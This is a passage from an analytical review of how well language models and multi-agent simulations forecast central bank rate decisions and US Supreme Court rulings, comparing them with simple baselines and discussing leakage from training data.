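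Scores have stayed around 70 since 2023, probably because of the labels as much as the models. Schlee and colleagues note that the phrase "act as appropriate" appears in a sentence from 2000 labelled neutral and in one from 2019 labelled dovish. *Op-Fed* quotes a sentence reporting that job losses had become smaller in 2009, which the annotators marked as dovish. An economist could reasonably read it as good news and mark it hawkish. A model that matches 73% of such labels may have read some of the other sentences correctly.

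The gain from market data creates a problem for forecasting. In the training years, 66% of sentences were hawkish when the Federal Reserve's rate had risen over the previous six months and 38% when it had fallen (presumably leaving out neutral sentences, since only a quarter of the whole set is hawkish). Tone therefore partly reflects the Committee's past decisions. If a researcher includes recent rates in the score and then finds that the score predicts rates, the result shows little about the wording.

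### Whether tone moves with later rates

Itaú, a Brazilian bank, publishes a stance index for Copom. According to Santos, the bank reports a correlation of 0.79 between the index and the rate change at the same meeting, and 0.77 with the change at the next one. Rate changes come in runs, so the latest change is a good guide to the next, and the index would have a high correlation with the next change even if it only reflected the latest one. The 0.77 should therefore be compared with the correlation between successive rate changes.

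Santos describes the Copom scores as descriptive, not as a validated forecast of rate decisions. The scores also show why tone can mislead: a committee can discuss its worries about inflation at length and still leave rates unchanged. A separate prompt rated each statement's forward guidance, the public signals about likely future decisions. From 2024 to August 2026, the average tone was clearly hawkish, at +0.24, while the average guidance was close to zero.

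In *Decoding Central Bank Communication*, Hartwig, Schäfer and Jüngling (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to rate the tone of 201 documents that the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB) published between 2019 and 2024. The model rated each document three times, using first only the text, then also what people knew up to the publication date, and finally everything it knew. They reported that the scores followed interest rates and inflation more closely than word counts did, and that changes in tone came up to six months before changes in rates.

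The three settings are sensible because they take the model's memory into account. But they are only instructions, and ChatGPT-5's training data almost certainly covered every rate change in the sample. The Hargress appeal showed that a model can ignore an instruction to forget. Similar scores in all three settings would therefore be reassuring only if there were other evidence that the model had followed the instructions.

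The six months are also a maximum, which for the FOMC is about four meetings. If the tone turned hawkish six months before the first increase and a forecaster then predicted an increase at every meeting, the forecaster would be wrong about three times before being right. Always predicting "no change" would be wrong only once. The period from 2019 to 2024 also contains few turning points. Each bank had one big round of increases, followed by its first cuts in 2024, and only the Federal Reserve had made large cuts before that. The whole result therefore depends on a handful of changes of direction.

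Byun and colleagues trained a classifier on Federal Reserve language and used it to score the tone of 259 FOMC statements, 85 press conferences and 226 speeches by the Chair from 1999 to 2025. The tone of the statement had a correlation of 0.53 with the interest rate set that day, compared with 0.37 for the press conference. The press conference had the stronger correlation with future rates, peaking at 0.87 nine meetings later, while the statement's peaked at 0.79 seven meetings later.

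Their explanation is that the statement is less nuanced than the press conference. More than three quarters of the statements scored exactly −1, 0 or +1, meaning wholly dovish, neutral or wholly hawkish, while only a quarter of the press conferences did. In the summer of 2023, for example, the statements were entirely hawkish, but the Chair's answers to reporters included some dovish remarks. The explanation seems plausible, since a long session of questions gives more room for shades of opinion than a statement of a few paragraphs.

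The size of the difference is less certain. When Byun and colleagues used each tone separately to explain future rates, the two estimates were not statistically distinguishable. Press conferences began only in 2011, and rates since then have gone through two periods of increases and two of cuts. A peak correlation is measured at whichever time shift gives the best fit, so two series that rise and fall this slowly will show a high one.

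The press conference's advantage is in predicting decisions further ahead than the next one. When the same equation included the tones of both the statement and the press conference, a more hawkish press conference was associated with a lower rate for about the first four meetings and with a higher rate only after that. The press conference transcript might therefore help someone forecast next year's rates, but the statement looks at least as useful for predicting the next meeting's decision.

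#### Evidence from other central banks

*Artificial Intelligence and Central Bank Communication* (Fanta and Horvath, 2023) addressed the next decision more directly, for the ECB. The researchers used 1,769 remarks by Governing Council members that Reuters reported between meetings from 2008 to 2016. ChatGPT labelled each remark as pointing towards easing, tightening or no change, and the researchers averaged the labels for each of 89 periods between meetings. The average helped to explain the next rate change even after they allowed for the previous change and market interest rates on the day before the meeting.

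Labels by human experts worked about as well as ChatGPT's, which makes it less likely that the model's memory of the decisions produced the result. But Fanta and Horvath fitted their equation to all 89 periods at once and did not use it to predict meetings outside that sample. They show that the remarks contained information about the decisions, but not that a forecaster could have used it at the time.

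Bernoth (2025), in *Dovish Coos or Hawkish Screech?*, built a longer ECB series, from 2003 to 2025, and found that it contained forward-looking information beyond the usual economic and financial data. The Bundesbank's *Monetary policy communication according to artificial intelligence* (2025) reports less encouraging results. Its language model, MILA, still rated the ECB's remarks on interest rates as dovish at first in 2021 and found a marked turn to hawkish during the tightening of 2022 and 2023. This suggests that much of the change in tone came with the rate increases. For the Bank of England, Fanta and Horvath cite older work that looks for the same kind of signal in the committee's published votes instead of its wording.

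The Australian evidence can be compared with both simple rules. In *Ornithologist*, a Reserve Bank of Australia working paper, Jones (2025) used two small language models to score the bank's minutes and statements by following human-written decision trees. Jones then put the scores of the previous two sets of minutes and statements into an equation with forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment, to explain whether the bank tightened, eased or did nothing at each of 183 meetings.

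Always answering "no change" would have been right for 73.2% of the 183 meetings. The equation was right for 79.2% with the scores from one language model and 76% with the scores from the other, a gain of 11 and 5 meetings. Once the scores were included, the economic forecasts no longer added anything significant, which suggests that the texts summarized them well. As with the ECB study, though, Jones tested the equation on the same meetings used to fit it. An equation with seven inputs will usually get a few extra meetings right that way, and the smaller gain could easily disappear on new meetings.

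Hallmark and Sokol's *The Predictive Power of Fedspeak* has a cleaner design, but it forecasts unemployment and inflation, not rate decisions. It uses more than 70,000 Bloomberg headlines about Federal Reserve officials and a language model whose training ended before the test period began. Adding the headlines to a standard forecasting model cut its errors for unemployment by a quarter to a half, depending on how far ahead it looked. The gains for inflation were smaller, and there were none one quarter ahead. The result is decent evidence that officials' words carry information about the economy that recent figures lack.

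### Forecasting a named decision

Byun and colleagues also ran what they call an out-of-sample forecast. They estimated how tone relates to the interest rate, updated the estimate after each meeting, and compared the errors with those of simpler rules. One of these, a version of the Taylor rule named after the economist John Taylor, uses only inflation and unemployment:

Rate = 2.5 + 1.5 × (inflation − target) + 2 × (normal unemployment − actual unemployment)

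With inflation one point above target and unemployment at its normal level, the rule gives a rate of 4%. Tone predicted decisions much better than this rule, and slightly better than an estimate based on the previous meeting's rate, which is close to predicting no change.

The equation relates the rate to the tone of the statement and press conference from the same meeting. Neither text is public before the decision, so the exercise measures how well the Committee's words match the rate it has just announced. The stated starting window is also puzzling because it runs from 1994 to 1997, before the first text in the sample. A fair test would use the tone from one meeting to predict the rate at the next.

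*Forecasting Federal Fund Rates with AI* (Chan-Lau, Quach and Shi, 2025), a paper from the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), set out to predict the FOMC's rate. The researchers used two recurrent neural networks, an LSTM and a GRU, which process figures in order and carry a memory from one month to the next. Each network took in 12 months of data on prices, jobs, output, markets and the rate itself. Starting in January 2016, the researchers retrained the networks each month on earlier data and predicted the next rate. They also gave economic data to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told it to act as a central bank adviser using only knowledge from before the forecast date, and ran it 100 times.

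The table gives their errors in percentage points. The root mean squared error puts more weight on large misses. Chan-Lau and colleagues did not report the error from always forecasting "no change", but the public record of rate changes allows a rough check. Between January 2016 and April 2025, the Committee moved its target by a total of 10.5 percentage points, counting both increases and cuts, over 112 months and about 75 meetings.

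| Forecaster | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM network | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| GRU network | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Same rate as last month | about 0.09 | about 0.2 |
| Same rate as at the last meeting | about 0.14 | about 0.27 |

The two networks made monthly forecasts, and neither had a smaller average miss than a forecast of "same as last month". Claude forecast the decision at each meeting. If its test covered the same years, its average miss was about the same as that of a "no change" forecast, and it did better only on the measure that gives large misses more weight. The large rate moves were the cuts of March 2020 and the increases of 2022, which are also the decisions most likely to have appeared in its training data.

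Claude's explanations also suggest hindsight. Its reasons for cutting rates to near zero in March 2020 included a sharp rise in unemployment and negative growth. Chan-Lau and colleagues note that the economic data were still strong when the Committee made those cuts, so the explanation referred to events from later in the spring. They acknowledge that hindsight may have helped the forecasts and may explain why they got worse towards the end of the sample. They also used revised economic data instead of the figures available at each date, which gave all three models a slight advantage.

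After 2020 the models' forecasts changed more often than the actual rate did. The networks missed the emergency cuts, predicted increases in 2021 while the Committee still regarded inflation as temporary, and predicted further cuts in early 2024 and 2025 that did not come at those times. Chan-Lau and colleagues read this as a possible shift in the Committee's behavior towards holding rates steady for longer. It could equally be a weakness of the models, since their design does not make "no change" the default, and the Committee left rates alone at about 64% of its meetings over the period.

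The AMRO study does not test wording either, because its prompt contained economic figures and no FOMC statements or minutes. Any information the language model had about the Committee's language came from its training. *FedSight AI* (2025), in which several language models play committee members, does use text such as the Beige Book, and reports 93.75% accuracy on recent meetings.

Chan-Lau and colleagues ran one trial in which the model could not have remembered the outcome. In April 2025 they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, for the FOMC's March 2025 decision, and mentioned the uncertainty over US tariffs in the prompt. It correctly answered "unchanged", which the simplest baseline would also have predicted.

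## Does simulating a rate-setting committee member by member improve the forecast?

The AMRO researchers asked one model for one answer. But the FOMC sets its rate by a vote among people who interpret the same figures differently, so several research teams have tried to simulate the members. They run a copy of a language model, called an agent, for each member or faction, let the agents discuss the economy and vote, and use the result as the forecast. Other researchers have simulated Supreme Court justices in a similar way.

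If simulating each member works, it could use information that a single tone score loses, such as who votes this year and how firmly each member holds a view. In the tests so far, most of the accuracy seems to come from what the simulated members read before their discussion begins.

### A simulated meeting, step by step

*MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) simulated the eight FOMC meetings of 2018 with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. For the May meeting, one agent received a profile of Jerome Powell, then the chair, covering his education, past jobs, leadership style and support for gradual rate increases. Four other agents played voting members, and two more played a staff economist and a legal expert.

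The economist agent read the Beige Book and Part A of the Tealbook and proposed three options, which were to raise, keep or cut the rate. Each of the five member agents read the same documents and formed a private opinion. The members then presented their opinions in random order, and in a second round each spoke three times after seeing what the others had said. The legal expert commented on the options, and the members voted to leave the rate unchanged, as the real Committee did.

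Nobody outside the Federal Reserve could have made this forecast in 2018, because the Tealbook was still confidential. The published prompt for Powell also contains the line "Viewpoint: Keep interest rates unchanged", which matches his vote. A language model helped write the profiles from speeches and earlier transcripts, and its training data may have included the outcome.

*FedSight AI* has three voting agents, each representing a type of policymaker that the researchers identified by grouping past FOMC members by traits such as hawkishness and length of service. An analyst agent reads the odds of a rate change implied by market prices, and an economist agent drafts three options. The voting agents also read the Beige Book, the dot plot (a chart of the interest rates that policymakers expect in the coming years), and economic data available two days before the meeting. In the most accurate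 version, called chain-of-draft, the agents reason in steps of at most 30 words and then revise them. This cut the text processed per meeting by a fifth.

Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, built the most detailed simulation. Twelve agents, mostly running on GPT-4o, play the voting members of the time. Each first recommends a rate and reports its confidence, c, from 0 to 1. The program turns the confidence into a margin of uncertainty around that rate, in percentage points:

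σ = 0.25 × (1 − c) / c

When a member hears an argument for another rate, the program treats it as a noisy signal and moves the member part of the way towards it:

Share of the gap covered = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here τ is the noise in the signal. Suppose τ is 0.125 and a member who favors 3.50% hears a case for 3.75%. A member who is 50% confident moves 80% of the way, to 3.70%, while one who is 80% confident moves only 20% of the way, to 3.55%. In a run for April 2026, each simulated member's average confidence was between 80% and 85%, which probably left little room for the discussion to change the result.

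The agents discuss the economy in one round and name their preferred rates in another. The simulated chair then proposes a rate. If a majority dissents, the median preferred rate becomes the decision instead.

### How many decisions the simulations got right

MiniFed matched the real decision at six of the eight meetings in 2018. The Committee raised rates at four of the eight, so always predicting "no change" would have been right four times. Every increase since 2015 had come at a meeting followed by a press conference. Predicting an increase at those meetings and no change at the others would have been right all eight times in 2018.

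Seok and colleagues suspected that the model's training data covered these meetings. They asked it how Cleveland car dealers had described demand in August and September 2018, and it answered correctly. They then told it to forget the September meeting, after which its answers mostly conflicted with the Beige Book. This shows that the model gives wrong answers when told to forget, but not that its simulated votes were free of hindsight.

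*FedSight AI* correctly forecast 15 of the 16 rate decisions of 2023 and 2024, an accuracy of 93.75%. Those decisions were nine holds, four increases and three cuts. The system got the direction right every time and missed the size of one move, presumably the half-point cut of September 2024, by a quarter of a point. A forecaster with a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100% could plausibly score 15 out of 16.

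The comparisons in the paper are not very demanding. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted the direction correctly at ten of the meetings. A linear regression did so at five, fewer than if it had always answered "no change". Repeating the direction of the previous decision would have been right at 12. On the 2018 meetings, *FedSight AI* got all eight decisions right and MiniFed got six, but *FedSight AI* also used market odds, and all eight decisions were years old when OpenAI trained the model.

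The system runs on GPT-4o, whose stated training cutoff is October 2023. Six of the 16 meetings came before that date, including all four rate increases. Memory is less likely to explain the forecasts for the ten later meetings, but the market odds may account for many of them, and the researchers did not report results without the odds.

Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, used a harder test of 60 meetings from 2000 to 2025, with 15 increases, 30 holds and 15 cuts. They excluded any decision that matched the one before or after it. Seven GPT-4o mini agents, ranging from strongly hawkish to strongly dovish, read the Beige Book, recent inflation and unemployment figures, and the last two rate decisions. They exchanged forecasts for up to ten rounds, and the most common forecast became the system's prediction. The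 system predicted 31 of the 60 decisions correctly. It never predicted a cut when the Committee raised rates or the reverse, but it found only four of the 15 cuts. Most of the decisions fall within the model's training period, so even this modest score may overstate the system's forecasting ability.

Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, built agents for 17 sitting policymakers, each able to search that person's past statements. The agents' combined vote was right for 17 of the 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025. A simple classifier was right for 22, using an index of how hawkish the agents' answers to 30 policy questions were. However, the index missed all six cuts, and on meetings after the model's training cutoff it did no better than always predicting a hold.

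Kazinnik and Sinclair ran by far the largest test, covering 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. The table counts only the direction of each decision. The results for the two simple rules come from the papers or from the public record of rate changes.

| Simulation | Meetings | Right | "No change" every time | Same as last meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniFed | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| FedSight AI, chain-of-draft | 16 | 16 | 9 | 12 |
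| Hawkish-dovish debate | 60 | 31 | 30 | 0 |
| Policymaker agents, direct vote | 32 | 17 | 15 | 25 |
| FOMC In Silico, all meetings | 218 | 198 | 144 | not reported |
| FOMC In Silico, since September 2023 | 23 | 18 | 17 | 18 |

The strong result for all 218 meetings could partly reflect memorized decisions. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked GPT-4o for each past decision without supplying any data, it was right for 97% of the meetings. They argue that the simulation did not use this memory, because its average error was 0.082 percentage points before the training cutoff and 0.091 after it, and because nine of the ten largest errors came at meetings the model could recall.

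The second point has some merit, but the first does not account for the later period being easier to forecast. Always forecasting "no change" would have missed by about 0.13 points on average before the cutoff and about 0.08 after it, since the Committee changed rates at only six of the 22 later meetings. The simulation therefore beat this simple baseline comfortably on decisions that GPT-4o had probably read about, and did slightly worse than the baseline on the rest. Twenty-two meetings are too few to settle the question, and they include no rate increases, which the simulation had handled best.

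Kazinnik and Sinclair also keep a record of live forecasts. In April 2026 they forecast a cut that month and an increase in June, but the Committee held rates at both meetings. A corrected version of the program gives a hold at both, but they ran it after the results were known, and their formal record starts with July. They correctly forecast a hold for July. In September the Committee raised the target range to 3.75–4%, whereas the corrected version's baseline scenario had earlier projected a rate near 3.6% for the rest of the year. That scenario assumed a fading oil shock and lower inflation than actually occurred, so the economic assumptions explain at least part of the miss.

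### What the discussion adds

A fair test of the debate rounds compares them with an average of independent answers from the same agents. Kazinnik and Sinclair did this and found no gain in accuracy. The average error was 0.083 points with discussion and 0.080 when they combined the agents' first opinions without it. Applying a formula that mimics committee voting to the same opinions gave 0.075. The discussion mainly produced agreement, since removing the economic round or the chair's opening raised the number of dissents by roughly 40%.

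Takano and colleagues found that the F1 score rose from 0.399 for seven independent answers without assigned beliefs to 0.415 for the agents' first votes with beliefs, and to 0.476 after the debate. The gain from debate amounts to calling two more rate changes correctly, or four more holds, out of 60. They report a single set of results, with the model set to vary its answers, so a difference of this size could easily be luck. They also write that debate lessened the agents' bias towards "hold", but by their own counts hold votes rose from 234 to 296 out of 420. The *FedSight AI* paper doesn't test a version without discussion, and none of these studies reports how well one agent does when asked once.

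There is a statistical reason to expect little from adding agents. If each answer has error variance v and the errors of any two answers have correlation ρ, then for n answers:

Error variance of the average = v × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Copies of one model that read the same documents probably make much the same mistakes. Averaging twelve answers would cut the variance by 92% if their errors were independent, but by only 18% if the errors had a correlation of 0.8.

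The hidden-belief theory in the Takano paper runs into this problem. It describes how an agent should revise its belief θ, from strongly dovish to strongly hawkish, after seeing the others' answers:

P(θ | evidence, answers) ∝ P(evidence | θ) × P(θ) × Π P(answerⱼ | θ)

The product (Π) counts each answer as separate evidence. Six agents calling for an increase would weigh six times as much as one, even if they all repeated the same reading of the Beige Book. The experiment doesn't test the formula, because the researchers wrote each agent's belief into its prompt and did not estimate any of these probabilities.

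Real members may learn from each other, since each regional president arrives with reports from local businesses. Holm-Hadulla (2026) points out in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, a set of European Central Bank slides, that the simulated members all share the same information and differ only in their profiles, so a discussion can change how they weigh the facts but can't bring out new ones. Holm-Hadulla suggests giving members different sources, which would better test whether deliberation helps.

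### Simulated talk as evidence about the real meeting

The agents can sound a lot like the people they represent. Helm and Dassori gave each agent the first half of real statements by its policymaker and had it write the rest, then trained a classifier to tell the real endings from the generated ones. On a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (always detectable), the agents averaged 0.23, compared with 0.15 for two samples of the same person's real words. Yet when the same kind of agent was asked to vote, it beat a constant forecast of "hold" by only two meetings in 32, so imitating a policymaker's language is evidently much easier than predicting that person's vote.

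A correct decision doesn't validate the discussion either, because different discussions can end in the same decision. According to Holm-Hadulla, the simulation of the July 2025 meeting settled without dissent on 4.42%, which was inside the range that the Committee kept. At the real meeting, governors Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman dissented in favor of a cut. The forecast was right, but the simulated transcript overstated how united the Committee was.

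The 2026 simulations had a similar problem with individual members. Kazinnik and Sinclair's agents for Lisa Cook and Neel Kashkari leaned towards cuts. In a scenario with a renewed oil shock, both agents dissented in September in favour of a lower rate. The real Kashkari voted for an increase in July (PCBB, *FOMC*, 2026), and the real Cook did so in October (Gioino, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, 2026). Actual inflation was higher than in the scenario, which may explain some of this, but a profile built on a member's reputation can also go out of date. The profiles strongly affect the simulated rate. In a scenario with rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, replacing four of the twelve members with past hawks raised the projected year-end rate by about 1.1 points, and replacing four with past doves lowered it by about 0.6.

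Even a realistic number of simulated dissents would prove little, because Kazinnik and Sinclair set the threshold for dissent to match the historical rate. Researchers could check the simulated discussions directly against real transcripts, but these are published after five years, and a model may have been trained on the older ones. They could use a model trained before the latest transcripts were released, although its training data would still include the minutes of those meetings.

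### What the Committee will do and what it should do

Takano and colleagues asked their agents to predict whether the central bank would raise, hold or lower its rate, while Kazinnik and Sinclair asked each simulated member to recommend a rate. Combining the recommendations can produce a good forecast if each agent answers as the real member would. But an agent may instead give the model's own idea of sensible policy, which may differ from what the Committee decides.

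For example, in November 2022 the Committee raised rates by three-quarters of a point for the fourth time in a row. The simulation raised them by only about a quarter of a point, even though it had the actual rate and statement from the previous meeting. In January 2022 the simulation moved towards an increase while the Committee held, although Powell had said the previous December that the Committee would finish its bond purchases before raising rates. A forecaster asked what the Committee would do next would probably have given more weight to its recent habits and stated plans.

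Asking for a prediction also invites the model to use anything it knows, including market expectations and remembered outcomes, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that it understands the members. The wording can also blur the two questions. After asking for a prediction, the prompt in the Takano study adds that rate changes should come at an appropriate speed and that holding is not always the best approach. This is policy advice, and it may have contributed to the ten holds that the system wrongly forecast as changes. None of these studies tested both questions on the same agents and meetings, though the experiment would be easy to run.

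## How well do language models predict the US Supreme Court?

People and computer programs competed to forecast Supreme Court decisions long before anyone tried a language model. In the best-known contest, which covered the term that began in October 2002, Theodore Ruger and three colleagues asked 71 law professors and 12 practicing lawyers to forecast cases in their own fields before oral argument. The competing program used six facts about each case, including which court it came from, what kinds of party were involved, and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) reports that the program got 75% of the outcomes right, against 59% for the individual experts. Taking a vote among the experts on each case raised their score to 66%. The program and the experts did about equally well at predicting the justices' individual votes, at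 67–68%.

Ruger's method needed a fixed set of justices, so it couldn't be applied to most of the Court's history. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) used a random forest meant to work for any period. It used 16 facts about each vote, and they tested it on terms later than those it was trained on. From 1816 to 2015, it correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 decisions and 71.9% of about 240,000 votes, according to a news report reposted by The Living Library.

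Neither program used briefs or transcripts. Blind Judgement, a 2023 simulation, instead used nine small language models, each trained on one justice's opinions. In simulated votes on 96 real cases, the models did better than random guessing.

Always predicting reversal beats random guessing for this Court. The justices choose their cases and usually leave a ruling alone if they think the lower court got the law right, so they reverse most of the rulings they review. They reversed 63% over the 35 terms to 2015 and 73% in the 2024 term. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) puts the petitioner's historical success rate at 66% or more. According to ABA Journal's *Computer model uses SCOTUS arguments to predict outcomes*, Adam Liptak, who covered the Court for the New York Times, once said that two facts would get a forecaster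 to 70% "with your eyes closed": the petitioner usually wins, and the side that gets more questions usually loses.

### A model trained on briefs and arguments

Stiglitz, a law professor at Cornell, has published one of the most detailed tests of how well a language model predicts the Court's decisions. For about a thousand cases from the 2010 to 2024 terms, Stiglitz collected the lower court's ruling, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument. The forecast had to be ready when the argument ended, so Stiglitz left out press commentary and the date of the Court's decision, which can hint that the justices were divided.

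Whole documents contain many details that don't affect the result, and a model can easily learn false patterns from them. Stiglitz therefore used general-purpose language models to extract a structured summary of each case. It covered the legal question and what each possible rule would mean for courts and other institutions. It also recorded how often each justice questioned each side, whether the questions were friendly or hostile, and who interrupted whom.

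The forecaster is Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that anyone can download from Meta. Stiglitz trained it further on the justices' votes from the 2010 to 2023 terms and held out the 2024 term for testing. Given a case and a justice, the model returns the probability that the justice will vote to reverse. The forecast is the average of several runs, each with different parts of the network switched off at random.

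Nine separate probabilities don't settle how likely a majority is, because justices often vote together. Suppose each of the nine has a 60% chance of voting to reverse. If they voted independently, at least five would do so 73% of the time. If they always voted as a block, the chance of reversal would be just 60%. Stiglitz deals with this by simulating each case 10,000 times. Each simulated vote depends partly on a random number M that all nine justices share, which represents whatever pulls them in the same direction, and partly on a random number ε that belongs to one justice. In its standard form, the method computes for justice i:

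Zᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ

Justice i votes to reverse if Zᵢ falls in the lowest fraction pᵢ of its distribution, where pᵢ is the model's probability that the justice votes to reverse. The value of ρ can range from 0 (independent votes) to 1 (votes that depend only on the shared number). Stiglitz chose it using validation data. The forecast for the case is the share of the 10,000 trials in which a majority votes to reverse.

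This design tests real forecasting better than most. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the 2024 term opened, so its training data cannot include that term's rulings. Splitting the data by date also prevents the model from learning how the Court was leaning that term from other cases in the same term. The data preparation may be a weak point. If any of the general-purpose models that summarized the cases had training data running into 2025, their descriptions of what was at stake could hint at the result. The test doesn't show whether this happened.

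### Forty-six cases against forty-one

FantasySCOTUS, an online league, provides a human comparison. Josh Blackman, one of the three researchers behind the random forest, founded it in 2009. Players forecast each justice's vote, and the league combines their forecasts into a crowd forecast. In the first season, the most active players got almost 65% of cases right. The crowd was 83% accurate in the 2023 term and 76% accurate in the 2024 term, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025).

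Stiglitz also reran the older programs on the 2024 term. The table gives the percentage of votes and of case outcomes that each forecaster got right.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74 | 82 |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81 | 76 |
| Random forest | 68 | 75 |
| Random forest, using only facts known at oral argument | 68 | 73 |
| Ruger's method, slightly simplified | 68 | 72 |
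| "Reverse" every time | 65 | 73 |

The older programs predicted case outcomes no better than always guessing "reverse", except for the version of the random forest that could use information from after the argument. Blackman wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that a lawyer can now get a far more accurate forecast from an AI agent than from the algorithm he and his colleagues built. The comparison with the older programs fits that view, but the language models' margin over always guessing "reverse" is small.

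The model was right in 46 of the 56 test cases, five more than the simplest possible rule, which is to predict "reverse" every time. The crowd was right in 42 of the 55 cases that the league counted, four fewer than the model. The gap between the model and the crowd may be smaller than that. Stiglitz breaks down 54 of the cases by the size of the majority, and by those figures the model was right in 44 and the crowd in 42.

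With 56 cases, a score of 82% is compatible with a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 90%, a range that includes all the other scores in the last column. A more exact way to compare the model with the simple rule is to look only at the nine cases where they disagreed. The model forecast "affirm" in all nine and was right in seven. Nine cases chosen at random would have included two or three affirmances, so the model clearly can recognize some of them. But it improves on the rule only if it is right in more than half of its disagreements. If each one were a coin toss, it would get at least seven of the nine right about 9% of the time, so the evidence favors the model but is not conclusive.

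The 501 votes are a larger sample, and the model got about 45 more of them right than always predicting "reverse" would have. Justices in the same case hear the same argument and often agree, so the votes aren't independent tests, but a gain of that size is harder to attribute to luck. The crowd got roughly 30 more votes right than the model.

The model did better on cases while the crowd did better on votes. This can happen because, as Feldman notes, a forecaster can get most of the votes in a case right and still miss the outcome by misjudging the justices who decide it, or can pick the winner while being wrong about several votes. For example, if the Court reverses 9–0, a forecast of a 5–4 reversal gets four votes wrong and the outcome right. The "reverse" rule also does eight points better on cases than on votes, as the model does, so much of the model's advantage on cases probably comes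 from how often the Court reverses.

The crowd also had more information than the model. Players can read commentary, notice how long the Court is taking, and change their forecasts until the ruling comes out, while the model's forecast was fixed at the end of the argument. But the crowd did poorly in 2024, and the model's 82% would have fallen just short of the crowd's score for the previous term. The league's announcement also credits the winner, a politics student named Kirill Muzyka, with 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points, which would mean 484 of 495 votes right. That is so far ahead of everyone else that it may be a misprint.

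Small details of data preparation can also matter as much as the choice of model. Stiglitz reports that fixing a formatting error in some training data raised accuracy by two to four percentage points.

### Are the probabilities any good?

Stiglitz's model had a Brier score of 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases. A forecaster who gave every vote the same 65% chance of "reverse" would score about 0.23, and one who gave every case the same chance, near the Court's usual rate, would score about 0.20. The model therefore improves on the base rate by about a quarter for votes and a fifth for cases. Stiglitz compares the vote score with a less fair baseline, the 0.35 of a forecaster who is always certain of "reverse". The general-purpose model that Zhang and colleagues checked for leaked facts scored slightly worse than Stiglitz's, on a different set of Supreme Court cases.

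Stiglitz also measured calibration, which earlier forecasters of the Court had not reported. The method sorts the forecasts into ten bins, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of those votes that really were votes to reverse. The expected calibration error is the average gap, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (votes in bin / all votes) × |share that reversed − average forecast|

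The error was 0.058, so the stated probability of a vote was off by about six percentage points on average, which is respectable for a model of this kind. There were too few forecasts of whole cases to fill ten bins, and with three bins the error was 0.09.

This makes the model's confidence more useful than its accuracy. The model predicted "reverse" in 47 of 56 cases, so a lawyer can learn little from its predictions alone, but could plan around the difference between a 55% and a 90% chance if the calibration holds in later terms.

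### Missed affirmances

Eight of the model's ten errors were affirmances that it had forecast as reversals. Stiglitz lists six unanimous affirmances and reports that the model got just one of them right, *Rivers v. Guerrero*. It missed, among others, *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Court let stand a law that could force the sale or shutdown of the app. It also missed both of the affirmances decided 5–4. (Stiglitz's breakdown by majority size implies three wrong forecasts among the unanimous cases, not five, so one of the two counts must be off. The total of eight missed affirmances doesn't depend on it.)

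Stiglitz's explanation is that the model predicts the more common outcome when a case gives it only a weak signal. This is sensible if the aim is high accuracy. It is much less helpful to a client who won in the lower court and wants to know whether the ruling will stand, because the model correctly predicted fewer than half of the affirmances.

A similar pattern appears among the justices. The share of each justice's votes that were to reverse can be calculated to within a percentage point or two from the error rates in Stiglitz's table, though the table doesn't list it. A forecaster who always predicted "reverse" for a justice would be right that share of the time.

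| Justice | Model's accuracy (%) | "Reverse" every time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | 86 | 68 |
| Jackson | 86 | 71 |
| Roberts | 77 | 73 |
| Kavanaugh | 74 | 74 |
| Kagan | 71 | 66 |
| Gorsuch | 70 | 55 |
| Thomas | 70 | 59 |
| Barrett | 70 | 66 |
| Alito | 67 | 56 |

Stiglitz calls Roberts one of the more predictable justices and Alito one of the least, but the model beat the simple rule by 11 points for Alito and only four for Roberts. It gained most for justices at the two ends of the Court and little or nothing for Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett, who often cast the deciding votes in divided cases. Each figure rests on fewer than 60 votes, so the smaller differences mean little, but the overall pattern is what one would expect from a model that has mainly learned ideology.

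Relying on ideology also sometimes led the model to wrong predictions for the most liberal and most conservative justices. In *Thompson v. United States*, a man had been convicted of making false statements to a bank regulator, and the Court held that the law covers false statements but not merely misleading ones. The model predicted that Alito and Thomas would side with the prosecution, but both voted to reverse. Stiglitz suggests that their habit of reading statutes literally outweighed their usual skepticism towards criminal defendants. This seems plausible, though it is an explanation after the fact.

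The size of the majority did not reliably indicate how hard a case was to predict. The model got 20 of the 23 unanimous cases right, eight of nine decided 6–3, and only six of ten decided 7–2. It was right in 90% of the cases decided in June, its best month. Cases decided late in the term are often contested, but many divide the justices along familiar lines. Muzyka, who relies mostly on oral argument, similarly said that human forecasters find technical cases about statutes harder to predict than famous constitutional ones, because the justices often come to the technical cases without firm views.

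The breakdown by subject is much less reliable. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted six of ten criminal procedure cases and 11 of 12 judicial power cases, which Stiglitz reads as a possible sign that judges have more discretion in criminal procedure. But with only ten criminal procedure cases, a single case changes that score by ten percentage points.

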